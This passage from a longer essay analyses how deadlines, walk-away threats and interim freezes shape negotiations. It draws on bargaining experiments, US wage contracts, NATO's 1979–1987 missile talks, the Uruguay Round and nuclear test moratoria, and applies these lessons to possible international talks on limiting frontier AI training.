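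Parties may also wait because they are too optimistic about their own bargaining power, as in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*. In that model, the deadline effect disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers quickly enough. In Fanning's main model the deadline is also random, but agreements still bunch near the end. Whether keeping the exact date uncertain would prevent a last-minute rush may therefore depend on why the parties are waiting.

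*Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* applies a related idea to politics. Optimistic parties postpone agreement if they expect bargaining power to become more durable later, since each hopes to hold the advantage when that happens. An approaching deadline or election therefore causes gridlock. The mechanism differs from that in the 60/40 example, where nobody is too optimistic, but in both cases little happens in the months before the date.

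### Bargaining in the laboratory

*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) found that when pairs of players bargained under a fixed time limit in experiments, agreements were concentrated in the final seconds. An earlier experiment by Roth and Malouf (1979), which Fanning and Wolitzky describe, shows what such players were arguing about. Pairs exchanged messages by computer and divided up the chances of winning a prize. In some pairs, one player's prize was three times as large as the other's. Those pairs tended to settle on one of two divisions, each with a claim to be fair. They either split the chances equally or gave the low-prize player a 75% chance to equalize their expected winnings. Agreements came close to the deadline, and some pairs never agreed.

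Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) write in *Bargaining under a deadline* that the bunching of agreements just before a deadline holds up across experimental conditions far better than other results of bargaining do. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to test whether people use a deadline to gain an advantage, which bunching alone does not show. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, each worth five cents. If the responder refuses, the proposer can either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. Without a deadline, players who cared only about money would give the responder 24 tokens, since the proposer would always rather raise the offer than get nothing. With a deadline, the proposer could wait until the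 last second and offer a single token, leaving no time for another offer. In theory, adding a deadline therefore shifts nearly the whole sum from the responder to the proposer.

The 96 participants, mostly students, each played 25 games with changing partners. Their agreements were much more even than the theory predicts, but they moved in the predicted direction.

| Time limit | Average tokens to the responder, out of 25 | Games without agreement |
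|---|---|---|
| None | 13.34 | 13% |
| Three minutes | 11.48 | 20% |
| One minute | 10.52 | 22% |

The failure rates for the timed games are calculated from the number of agreements that Gneezy and colleagues report. Time ran out far more often in the one-minute game than in the three-minute game, so some of the failures in the one-minute game may have been due to slow typing or slow decisions.

The three-minute limit also made the bargaining longer. On average, proposers made their last offer about a minute later than when they had no limit. Under the limit, 76% of agreements came in the last 20 seconds. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final offer, which suggests that the proposers were causing the delay. The Soviet negotiators may have been doing something similar in the autumn of 1990, when they raised their demands as the Paris summit approached.

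In another version, the proposer could abandon the first responder and turn to a second. Average accepted offers fell to 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with one, and only one of the 225 games with a deadline ended without agreement. This resembles talks in which a leading country can sign with either of two partners. The comparison is less useful when the agreement needs one particular country.

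Only one player in that game could make offers. When both can, a shorter deadline may change how often people agree without changing who gains. At Bilkent University in Ankara in 2014 and 2015, experimenters had pairs of students exchange offers and written messages in a single negotiation to divide a salary budget. A quiz had already ranked the two students. The experimenters told them that the better performer had received two-thirds in the past, so one student could appeal to precedent and the other to equality. If they failed to agree, neither got any of the budget.

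Four of 89 pairs failed to agree when they had ten minutes to negotiate, compared with 22 of 70 when they had 90 seconds and eight of 21 when they had 45 seconds. Among pairs that agreed, the better performer's average share barely changed, at 59% with ten minutes and 60% with 90 seconds.

The pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged about five offers on average, so lack of time to make offers does not seem to explain the failures. They began as far apart as the other pairs, and those that reached agreement conceded about as much. Under the 90-second limit, 73% of agreements came in the last tenth of the time, compared with 41% under the ten-minute limit. The short limit may have done the most harm to pairs whose first offers were far apart, but the evidence is inconclusive.

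The failure rate in the 60/40 example is also higher under short deadlines, at 4% with one month and less than 1% with twelve. But a shorter deadline also avoids months of losses from delay, which more than makes up for the extra failures. The students lost nothing by using all ten minutes, so a shorter deadline had no such benefit for them. Their results therefore do not show that short deadlines are bad when delay causes losses.

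Other experiments give conflicting results on the effect of time pressure. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier studies and found that in most of them, time pressure made negotiators concede and cooperate more. *Bargaining under Time Pressure in an Experimental Ultimatum Game* (Sutter, Kocher and Strauss, 2003) tested a game with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and found that responders rejected about 60% of offers under a tight time limit and about 20% under a loose one. The difference disappeared when people played repeatedly, so results from first-time players may not apply to professional diplomats.

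### A deadline that only one side knows about

The deadlines discussed so far were common knowledge, but negotiators often have private ones, such as the date when a minister plans to resign or a cabinet will withdraw its support. Hiding such a date may seem sensible, since an opponent could exploit it.

*Bargaining with Deadlines* models a negotiation in which both sides have firm, secret deadlines. In theory, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the side facing it concedes everything. Neither can propose a compromise sooner, because an offer would suggest that it was running out of time.

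In the 60/40 example, suppose one side has a secret deadline of a month and the other thinks the talks are open-ended. The other side concedes at a rate of only 0.1 a month, so it will probably still be holding out when the month ends, and the side with the deadline will then have to concede. On average, the side with the deadline gets 40 and its opponent gets about 56. If it announces the deadline and its opponent believes it, both face the same deadline and each gets 46, which is 6 more than the first side gets by keeping the deadline secret.

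Moore (2004), in *Myopic Prediction, Self-Destructive Secrecy, and the Unexpected Benefits of Revealing Final Deadlines in Negotiation*, found that negotiators expected to do worse if they revealed their final deadline, but did better when they revealed it. Negotiators who kept the deadline secret hurried to concede while their opponents took their time, whereas revealing it made their opponents hurry too.

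The advice applies only if the date ends the talks for both sides. In the false-negotiation experiment, announcing the official's retirement date would not have helped the government's side, because the company was waiting for the successor. A government whose term is about to end should therefore ask whether the other states would lose the agreement after that date or would negotiate with its successor.

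### Five thousand wage negotiations

Wage talks offer evidence from experienced negotiators with a lot at stake. In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Cramton and Tracy (1992) examined 5,002 US contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. The natural deadline was the day the old contract expired.

Excluding contracts that the parties had replaced early, only 12% of negotiations settled before the expiry date. About 13% settled on that date and 18% the next day, so 31% settled at the deadline if we count both days. Of the negotiations still open, 15% settled on the expiry date and 24% the day after. That rate then dropped to around 4% a day and fell to about 2% within a week. In *Determinants of US Labor Disputes*, Cramton and Tracy likewise start counting a dispute one day after expiry, because so many contracts settle around the date.

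The other 57 negotiations missed the deadline. About ten of them led to strikes, and nearly all the rest were what Cramton and Tracy call holdouts, in which the workers stayed at their jobs without a new contract. During a holdout, American labour law bars the employer from changing the old terms on its own until the talks reach an impasse. So very little changed for most of these unions and firms when the deadline passed. After the first week, about 11% of the open disputes settled each week, so about half would still have been open six weeks later.

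In Cramton and Tracy's explanation, the union decides whether to strike or keep working when the deadline passes. If the old wage is still good, the union can keep working while it bargains. If inflation has eroded that wage, it has more to gain from a strike. Strikes were more common after real wages had dropped and when unemployment was falling, which fits this account. But unions that struck did not get a quick settlement. The median strike lasted 27 days, compared with 32 for the median holdout. Unions may have chosen to strike in the harder disputes, so this does not prove that strikes are ineffective, but it suggests that a costly consequence will not necessarily end a dispute quickly.

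Talks on frontier training could easily end up in something like a holdout, in which a union and a firm keep working under the old contract after it expires. Governments would be in a similar position if the deadline passed and developers went on training models under the existing national rules. Some governments would find that uncomfortable because a race costs money and carries risks, but one that was ahead might find it quite acceptable. Judging by the wage data, such a deadline would probably still bring a burst of agreements, but more than half of the disputes might continue past it.

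### From two players to many states

The bunching of agreements near the deadline is the result most likely to carry over to states. It appears among students, litigants, unions and firms, and the last weeks before the Paris summit of 1990 showed a similar pattern. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Students who miss a deadline lose a few dollars and never meet that partner again, whereas governments can reopen their talks the following month, so experiments probably exaggerate how final a deadline will seem to diplomats.

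The risk of missing a deadline can also grow with the number of parties, so a date that is fairly safe for two can be dangerous for twenty. Suppose a treaty depends on settling five separate disputes like the one in the 60/40 example, each between a different pair of states. If each dispute has a 4% chance of failure, the treaty fails about 18% of the time, and if each has a 25% chance, it fails about 76% of the time. These figures assume that the disputes are independent, which real ones are not. For example, a settlement between two large states may bring the smaller ones along.

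Theory offers little help with this. Fanning and Wolitzky list how to build a workable model of reputational bargaining among many parties as an open question. One difficulty is that a state in a large group may hold out, hoping that another state will make the necessary concession, a temptation absent when there are only two parties.

The shift in power that Gneezy and colleagues found depends on who can make the last offer. In their game, the same player always made it. In a large conference, it may be the chair who writes the final draft, or a few major states that agree on a text and present it to the others on the last night. A state that expects this has good reason to ask, before accepting any deadline, who will be allowed to write the final text.

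States also need more time than students to agree, because a delegation may have to consult several ministries and check the text in other languages, while a student concedes by pressing a button. As with Fanning's football clubs, a concession made in the last hour may come too late to count. A government's last chance to concede therefore comes some days or weeks before the official date, and it may differ between governments.

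## Making the threat to walk away credible

Governments can nearly always meet again the morning after a deadline, though we have assumed so far that the deadline ends the talks. A deadline therefore has force only if at least one party will leave when it passes and the others expect it to.

### When an alternative changes the terms

A second buyer's offer of £55,000 did not help Aruna because Mohan was already willing to pay £60,000. Under what economists call the outside-option principle, an alternative improves a negotiator's terms only if she would take it over the deal on offer. A 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues supported this principle.

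Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, repeated the test in Oslo in 2021 and 2022 with more extreme alternatives. Students took turns proposing how to divide 80 units of experimental money, which shrank by 10% after each refusal. The player answering an offer could also leave and take an alternative worth 20 or 60 units, in which case the other player got nothing. Without alternatives, theory predicts that the player answering the first offer would get 47% of the money, about 38 units. An alternative of 20 is worth less than that, so it should not change the outcome, but the proposer should have to match an alternative of 60 by offering 75%.

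When both players had the small alternative, responders received 47% or 48% on average, depending on whether chance or success in a coding task had decided who got which alternative. Responders with the large alternative received between 70% and 75%. The principle predicted poorly when a responder with 20 faced a proposer with 60. It implied that the responder would settle for 25%, because the proposer could leave on the next turn after a refusal, but these responders received 52% or 42%. Perhaps people give an alternative less weight when its owner can't use it at once.

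Players also left more often than they should have. Responders left in 26% of games when chance had assigned the alternatives, and in 41% when players had earned them. A proposer who understands the game offers just enough to make staying worthwhile, so no responder should leave. Each time a responder left with 20, the other 60 was lost.

An alternative can also discourage bluffing. In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) mixed students with computer players that always demanded 70%. Without alternatives, many students made the same demand, hoping to be mistaken for computers, and agreements came late. When players could leave with a third of the money, nobody had a reason to accept 30%, so bluffing became much rarer and delay fell. But here too players left too often, some because they would rather lose money than accept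 an unfair split, and overall they wasted as much as players without an alternative.

Not every experiment supports the theory. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) found that players without an alternative demanded more than predicted and that outcomes were often wasteful, although behaviour shifted in the predicted direction. An alternative may even hurt the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would pay. Buyers who value the good least show this by waiting. If the seller can break off and sell elsewhere, these buyers have less chance to show this, keener buyers become less willing to accept at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

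### The 60/40 example with an exit

In the earlier example, two states choose between two treaties, each worth 60 to the state that prefers it and 40 to the other. Suppose state A announces that it will leave the talks on 1 July unless state B has accepted A's treaty.

If both sides get 0 without a deal, B can ignore the announcement. On 2 July, A could still get 40 by conceding, or an average of 40 by continuing to talk, but it would get nothing by leaving. B is in the same position, so neither has reason to believe the other's threat to leave. An alternative worth 30 to A would not make its threat credible, because A would still prefer 40.

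Earlier, each side conceded 80% of the time when failure was worth 0, but those talks ended automatically at midnight. Here A has to end the talks itself, which it would rather not do.

Now suppose that leaving is worth 45 to A and 10 to B. A won't accept 40 when it can have 45, so B gains nothing by waiting for A to give in. B concedes, because 40 is better than the 10 it would get without a deal. A gets 60 even though leaving is worth only 45 to it, because leaving only has to be better for A than conceding.

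If leaving is worth 45 to each side, both threats are believable, and neither treaty will be accepted because each gives one side only 40. If the parties can divide the total of 100 differently, any split that gives each side at least 45 could still work, such as 50 each. But someone has to draft that text before 1 July. Otherwise both governments will carry out their threats and leave, and each will get 5 less than it would have from an even split. A designer who strengthens every party's alternatives makes their threats more believable but also reduces the range of treaties they would all accept.

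### Ways to bind oneself

A government with a poor alternative can try to set up a penalty for itself if it stays. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains this tactic with a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

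In the 60/40 example, staying at the table after 1 July is worth 40 to A. If leaving is worth 0, others will expect A to leave only if it faces a penalty of more than 40 for staying. If leaving is worth 30, a penalty of just over 10 is enough. A government with a better alternative therefore needs a smaller penalty to make its threat credible.

Governments can't usually place bets, but Schelling describes several substitutes. One is to negotiate under a law that can't be changed in time. If an American administration is bound by a statute, and Congress plainly won't meet in time to change it, other governments have to treat the statute's limits as fixed. Another is to send an agent with instructions that nobody can alter before the talks end. An agent may also have stronger reasons of its own to carry out a threat. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the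 driver it insures, because it has to consider future claims.

A leader can also make a public promise, so that voters would treat any retreat as appeasement. Schelling notes that this can't work in confidential talks, since a government can't stake its reputation on terms that nobody sees. He also expected democratic and totalitarian governments to differ in how far public opinion could bind them. A promise to uphold a principle tends to be firmer than a promise about a number, because there is rarely a good reason to stop at one figure and not the next.

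All these devices can fail. The seller of the house might find the man who took the bet and pay him a little to cancel it. Both sides might bind themselves before either learns what the other has done, as when two people post incompatible final offers on the same day. A government that has bound itself too tightly may be unable to retreat when it wants to. Schelling therefore advises negotiators to help an opponent find an excuse, so that it can give way without appearing to break its word.

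### Threatening to resume a dangerous race

In talks on frontier training, the obvious way to walk away is to go back to racing. A government that considers the race very dangerous will struggle to make that threat believable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that conceding is worth 40 to a state, while leaving the talks to race is worth 55 if it ends well and −100 if it ends in catastrophe. If the state puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, leaving is worth 0.95 × 55 − 0.05 × 100, or about 47. That is better than conceding, so others should take its threat to leave seriously. If it puts the chance at 20%, leaving is worth only 24, and it would rather concede. The threat stops being believable when the state's estimate reaches just under 10%. A government that publicly argues for a treaty by stressing the danger therefore weakens its own threat to leave, because the other delegations will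 know how it has described the risk.

One reply is that governments disagree about the danger. If A believes in the 5% risk and B in the 20% risk, leaving is worth 47 to A and 24 to B. B concedes, much as it did when the numbers were 45 and 10. So a walk-away threat can work between states that see the race differently, but it works for the less worried one, which gives every government a reason to appear less worried than it is. Schelling described the general tactic, in which a party pretends to believe, mistakenly, that carrying out its threat would do it little harm. In AI talks, that would mean playing down the risks in public, which could erode support at home for any limits.

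Another reply is that a state can leave the talks without racing. It might form a smaller coalition that limits training among its own members, or tighten export controls on the chips its rivals need. These options keep their value as the danger rises, because a government that fears the race has more reason to slow a rival down. Its legislature could also write the export controls into law in advance, to take effect on a given date.

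A threat to form a coalition without the leading developer may not be credible, because the coalition would restrain its members while that developer went on training, and they might well prefer the other side's treaty. The threat is stronger if the members control something the outsiders need. Threatening export controls has a similar problem, since they cost the exporting country sales and encourage its rivals to make their own chips. The threat also works only if the rival expects to avoid the controls by signing. If China thought that the United States would tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks, the threat would be fully credible but would give China no reason to concede.

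### NATO's missiles, 1979 to 1987

NATO once set a date for a consequence of this kind. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with several nuclear warheads that could reach Western Europe. NATO had no comparable land-based missiles there. On 12 December 1979 its ministers decided to station 464 American cruise missiles and 108 launchers for American Pershing II missiles in Europe, and to pursue arms control in parallel. German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979) explains that deployment was to begin in 1983 if the Soviet Union had not stopped deploying SS-20s by then. NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979) states that the arms control effort aimed "to obviate the need for such deployments".

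NATO would keep negotiating and deploy anyway rather than threaten to leave the talks, so its alternative did not depend on the talks collapsing.

ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from an American diplomatic history association, describes the two sides' positions when talks opened in November 1981: President Reagan proposed that both countries go to zero, while the Soviet Union wanted to stop the Pershing IIs and keep its SS-20s. The following summer the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, discussed a compromise on a walk outside Geneva. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a book about Nitze, the United States would limit its cruise missiles and give up the Pershing II in return for sharp Soviet reductions. Two sides with good alternatives need this sort of compromise, but this one failed.

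On 26 October 1983, as the date approached, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, issued an ultimatum. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that he also offered to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 243 to about 140 if NATO cancelled its missiles altogether. He had previously offered to cut them to 162. In November the West German parliament approved the missiles, the first Pershing IIs arrived, and the Soviet negotiators walked out.

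Both sides carried out their threats. The outside-option principle explains NATO's behaviour fairly well. Even Andropov's last offer left about 140 Soviet missiles facing none of NATO's, and the allies preferred deployment to that. They had also announced the plan publicly and together, so any government that backed out would have embarrassed the rest. The threat's weak point was that the host countries could still refuse the missiles. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American strategic-arms negotiator recalls that Nitze wrongly doubted that the Germans would accept them. If Nitze could misjudge this, Soviet leaders had some reason to wait for the vote before offering more.

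The Soviet threat was just as genuine, but it didn't move NATO, because the allies preferred deploying the missiles to keeping the talks going. Leaving didn't stop the deployments either. The Soviet Union also suspended the talks on long-range weapons, and in December 1983 the delegations went home with no date to return. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) says the Soviet side decided to resume only after host countries had taken the missiles. The Soviet Union did get something for returning. The American memoir says that in January 1985 Moscow made talks on space weapons and missile defence a condition, which the Americans opposed. The negotiations resumed as the joint Nuclear and Space Talks, on 12 March 1985 according to *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1987), a paper by the US arms control agency, ACDA.

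The treaty that the two countries signed on 8 December 1987 eliminated 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones. This was much closer to Reagan's 1981 proposal than to anything Andropov had offered. ADST mainly credits the unity of NATO's members, while Brookings (2016) puts more weight on the two leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power the day before the talks resumed, doubted that a failing economy should support such a large military, and Reagan became more interested in serious reductions in his second term. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* (Savranskaya and Blanton) likewise describes a stalemate that lasted from 1983 until Gorbachev came to power.

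The deployments probably did affect the terms. Without them, the United States would have had no missiles of this kind in Europe to trade, and it is hard to see why the Soviet Union would have given up so many. They explain the timing much less well, since the missiles had been arriving for four years before the treaty, under three Soviet leaders. At the end of 1983, NATO's rule would have looked like a failure, with no treaty, no talks and more missiles in Europe. Missiles keep their value as bargaining chips for years, but in an AI race where the leader is only months ahead, the original terms could be worthless if the other side took four years to return and agree.

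### The Uruguay Round, 1986 to 1993

The Uruguay Round of trade talks, held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), missed one deadline and met another. It began in September 1986 and was due to end at a meeting of ministers in Brussels in December 1990. Just before the meeting, the head of GATT, Arthur Dunkel, said that if it failed, governments would return to the table "very soon", according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1990). The US administration was negotiating under "fast-track" authority, by which Congress agrees to vote on a trade agreement without amending it. SUNS also reported a warning from the US senator Max Baucus that this authority would expire on 1 March and that Congress would not renew it.

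The Brussels meeting broke down over farming. Raghavan (1990), in *Uruguay Round Talks Adjourned Indefinitely, but May Be Revived*, reports that the Swedish agriculture minister proposed cutting domestic support, border protection and export subsidies by 30% over five years. The European Community, Japan and South Korea refused even to negotiate on that basis. Argentina and Brazil, with American support, then called off the farm talks, and soon withdrew from all the other negotiations.

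Their walkout was believable because agriculture was what they most wanted from the round, and a deal without it was worth little to them. The walkout ended the meeting, since GATT worked by consensus. But Argentina and Brazil had not said what they would do next, and nobody wanted the blame for a trade war. The next day the ministers extended the round "for a brief period" in a five-minute session. The Community asked for a definite January date to resume talks. The United States and others refused, and the American trade representative, Carla Hills, said nobody would return until there was a basis for serious negotiation. Bush (1990), in *Statement on the Uruguay Round Multilateral Trade Negotiations*, blamed the Community, Japan and South Korea by name. Some Community officials privately expected a deal by March.

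It took three more years. Congress renewed the authority, so Baucus's warning was wrong. Congress was like Schelling's third person, who holds the bet and can cancel it. Foreign governments had learned that if they missed an American deadline, the Americans would probably get another.

In June 1993 Congress renewed the authority again, but only until 15 December. This time the negotiators finished on that day. Schmidt, the chief American negotiator, gives much of the credit to the date in the memoir *How We Created the WTO* (2015). It left enough time to finish but not enough to delay. Dunkel's successor, Peter Sutherland, and many world leaders repeated the date constantly and put their reputations behind it in a way that Dunkel had not. Schmidt thinks it also helped that the date fell just before the holidays, because with a January deadline everyone would have gone home for Christmas and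 lost momentum.

The law also changed what would happen if negotiators missed the deadline. In Brussels, ministers could continue the talks by agreeing to meet again. After 15 December 1993, the American administration would have needed another vote in Congress before it could promise any partner a quick decision. Congress had given such approval before, so the law alone can't explain why governments took this deadline seriously.

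Schmidt points to other changes. The main economies were growing or confident, relations among the large powers were unusually good, and both American parties supported freer trade. The round had come to cover so many issues that most countries could see something to gain. India, for example, accepted intellectual property rules partly because the United States was opening its textile market. The Americans and Europeans had also spent years narrowing their dispute over farm subsidies. As in Vienna, the successful deadline came after the main obstacle had begun to ease, so comparing 1990 with 1993 makes the deadline alone seem more effective than it was.

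Some of the last-minute concessions had also been agreed earlier. Weeks before the end, Japan had privately agreed to open its rice market. The negotiators still held "final negotiations" on rice over the last weekend, with the Japanese foreign minister flying in and television cameras outside. On 13 December the Japanese prime minister told the country that last-ditch efforts had failed and that it had to give way. Japan's leaders needed the kind of excuse that Schelling recommends, and the deadline gave them one. Dating concessions by when they became public would wrongly place this one in the final 48 hours.

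The United States and the European Union settled most of their remaining differences in meetings that ran into the early hours of 14 December. Smaller countries had less control over how the talks ended. The Independent cited a senior Asian delegate as saying that the US and the EU had repeatedly reopened finished deals during the last week. With so little time left, a country that objected risked losing the whole agreement, which by then covered 117 countries and, according to the Boston Fed's *The Uruguay Round of Trade Negotiations*, ran to more than 26,000 pages.

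## Deciding whether training stops while the talks go on

Trade and missile negotiators threatened to leave while tariffs and deployments continued much as before. A designer of talks can change this with an interim freeze, which halts the disputed activity while the talks go on. Who gains from delay depends largely on whether there is a freeze and whether anyone can check it.

### Who gains from each month of talks

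In the example of two rival treaties, each state loses 2 for every month without a treaty. Suppose state A is ahead in frontier training and widens its lead every month, and that A gains 3 a month from this and state B loses 3. While both keep training, A gains a net 1 for each month of talks and B loses 5. Now suppose both promise to stop, but nobody checks and B keeps training in secret. If B gains 3 a month from this and A loses 3, B gains a net 1 a month and A loses 5. If both stop and each can see that the other has stopped, each loses 2 a month and neither has a reason to stall.

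Even an honest freeze can slow the talks. Delay hurts governments partly because the race is dangerous, and a freeze removes that danger while it lasts. Governments then lose less with each month of delay, so they wait longer to agree, as in the earlier example. An end date restores some of the pressure, because the race resumes if the parties have not agreed by then.

The table shows whether another month of talks improves or worsens each party's position against its rivals, and what would reverse the entry.

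| Party | Training continues | Training stops, nobody inspects | Training stops, inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that is ahead | Better. Reverses if its rival is closing the gap. | Worse, since a rival may train in secret. Reverses if the leader can cheat more easily. | Slightly worse, since rivals can still build data centres. Reverses if a rival was about to overtake it. |
| State that is behind | Worse. Reverses if it can copy the leader faster than the leader advances. | Better, if it can train in secret. Reverses if leaks would expose it but not the leader. | Slightly better, since the leader stands still. Reverses if sanctions weaken it every month. |
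| State outside the talks | Worse, since it falls behind everyone. Reverses if the leaders release models that it can copy. | Better, since it can catch up. Reverses if the participants cut off its chips. | Better, for the same reason and with the same exception. |

### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments improve nuclear weapons by testing them, so a halt to testing is a fairly close precedent for a halt to training. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to follow, but they continued. That summer, experts met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). They left unclear who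 would staff the posts and how to decide when a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection.

The day after the Geneva experts finished, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under a later agreement, he would extend the halt a year at a time, provided that inspection was working and other arms control was making progress.

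The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a one-year halt to nuclear tests would be meaningless because a government needed exactly a year to prepare its next series. His reply, which the Soviet diplomat Arkadev (1958) forwarded to the United Nations in *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*, also proposed limiting the negotiations to two or three weeks. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the talks opened on 31 October 1958 and ended more than three years later, when the Soviet Union walked out after 353 meetings.

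All three governments fitted in more tests during September and October 1958. Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that Soviet tests had continued into the first week of the talks. After that the halt held, but its end date soon stopped mattering. In August 1959 the United States and Britain moved the date from 31 October to 31 December. Time reported that the Americans wanted more time because the talks were in recess until 12 October, and the less than three weeks left before the original date would not be enough for progress. The Soviet government then promised not to test unless the Western powers did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*.

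In December 1959, Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). The United States was now free to test but would announce any tests beforehand, and its laboratories would keep developing weapons. So from January 1960 the moratorium consisted of separate national promises, with no inspection and no end date.

The negotiators came close to a treaty that spring. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. They had not yet settled the number of inspections or the length of that moratorium when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May. Leaders might have settled both points at the summit, but it collapsed. By August the Americans were suggesting 20 inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three.

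The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in two months. In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), an address given the following March, President Kennedy said the Soviets had prepared in secret for many months while the West negotiated in good faith. The Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), written by American intelligence analysts in the week after the first test, had described the site preparations as contingent. The analysts thought Soviet leaders had probably decided to test only in late July, under pressure from their military and during the crisis over Berlin. Earlier in the year, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to test first and take the blame. The moratorium had become a war of attrition in which each government waited for the other to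 break it. France, which had never joined, had been testing since February 1960, and Moscow cited the French tests as a justification.

Whatever the motive, the preparations gave the Soviet Union a head start. By Kennedy's figures, it had conducted 16 tests of about a megaton or more before that autumn and conducted 14 more in two months, while the United States had conducted 20 in total. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Kennedy said his government had looked into keeping its laboratories on standby during a moratorium and had found it impossible, because top scientists would not stay with an experiment that might never happen.

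The Soviet Union resumed testing openly, although the moratorium's collapse is often blamed on the lack of inspection and Kennedy vowed never again to offer an uninspected one. The Soviet advantage came from preparing for the tests during the moratorium. The control posts that the experts had designed would have detected explosions, but only inspectors with access to test sites might have noticed the preparations. A freeze on AI training has the same weakness if inspectors look only for large training runs while a state builds data centres and improves its methods, ready for when the freeze ends.

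Kennedy's address also set a deadline. If the Soviet Union signed a treaty with inspection before late April, the United States would not hold its tests. Otherwise the tests would go ahead while the talks continued, much as NATO later combined missile deployments with negotiation. The Soviet Union did not sign, and the tests went ahead. In January 1963, Kennedy tried a much narrower freeze. He postponed underground tests during a round of talks, but kept the site ready and refused to accept another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

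Those talks failed to settle the inspection dispute, although the gap had shrunk. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections a year, and Khrushchev would accept two or three. The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. Burr and Montford point out that underground testing then became routine and the arms race continued there. The threat to test in 1962 had not produced the treaty by its deadline. The shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's decision to accept a partial ban seem to have mattered more.

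### A date in American law

By the early 1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed and Congress was less willing to pay for nuclear tests. In August 1992 Senator Mark Hatfield and his allies proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record. It would prohibit American tests until July 1993, allow at most 15 over four years, mainly to check safety features, and prohibit underground tests after 30 September 1996. The president would also have to give Congress a yearly plan for achieving a multilateral ban by that September date.

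That draft would have stopped American tests whatever other countries did, but Congress added an exception before passing the law. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains that the prohibition would lift if a foreign state tested after the date. At least legally, the clause protected the United States from the position it had been in during 1961. It also gave other governments a reason not to test, since a test by any of them would lift the American ban. The United States never used its 15 permitted tests, because President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and urged others to join it.

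Formal negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body that decides by consensus. Arguments over a mandate had blocked progress there since the 1980s, according to *History of the Treaty*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. Many non-aligned states wanted to finish by April 1995, before a conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they feared the nuclear powers would lose interest after securing the extension. The nuclear powers rejected any timetable, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that some wanted to rule out finishing before 1996.

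The non-aligned states had some leverage, because the nuclear powers wanted the extension. In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely, and its members pledged to complete the test ban no later than 1996. The UN General Assembly repeated the date in a resolution that December.

France and China kept testing during the talks. After one of the Chinese tests, The Independent counted 192 tests for France and 43 for China, and described both governments as taking their last opportunity before a ban. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 by then. France announced its final test in January 1996, according to the White House's *France Conducts Its Last Nuclear Test* (1996). China conducted its last test at the end of July, the day before its moratorium began, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1996).

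An incomplete freeze may have helped these talks finish. A full freeze in 1994 would have given France and China a reason to oppose a treaty, or to keep the talks open until they could resume testing. They knew from the target date how long they had to test, and once they had finished, they lost less by signing. The same approach would be dangerous in AI, because a deadline that leaves training unrestricted until the last day gives every developer a reason to train its largest model before then. Unlike a nuclear test, that model may also speed up the next round of research.

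### The test ban treaty of 1996

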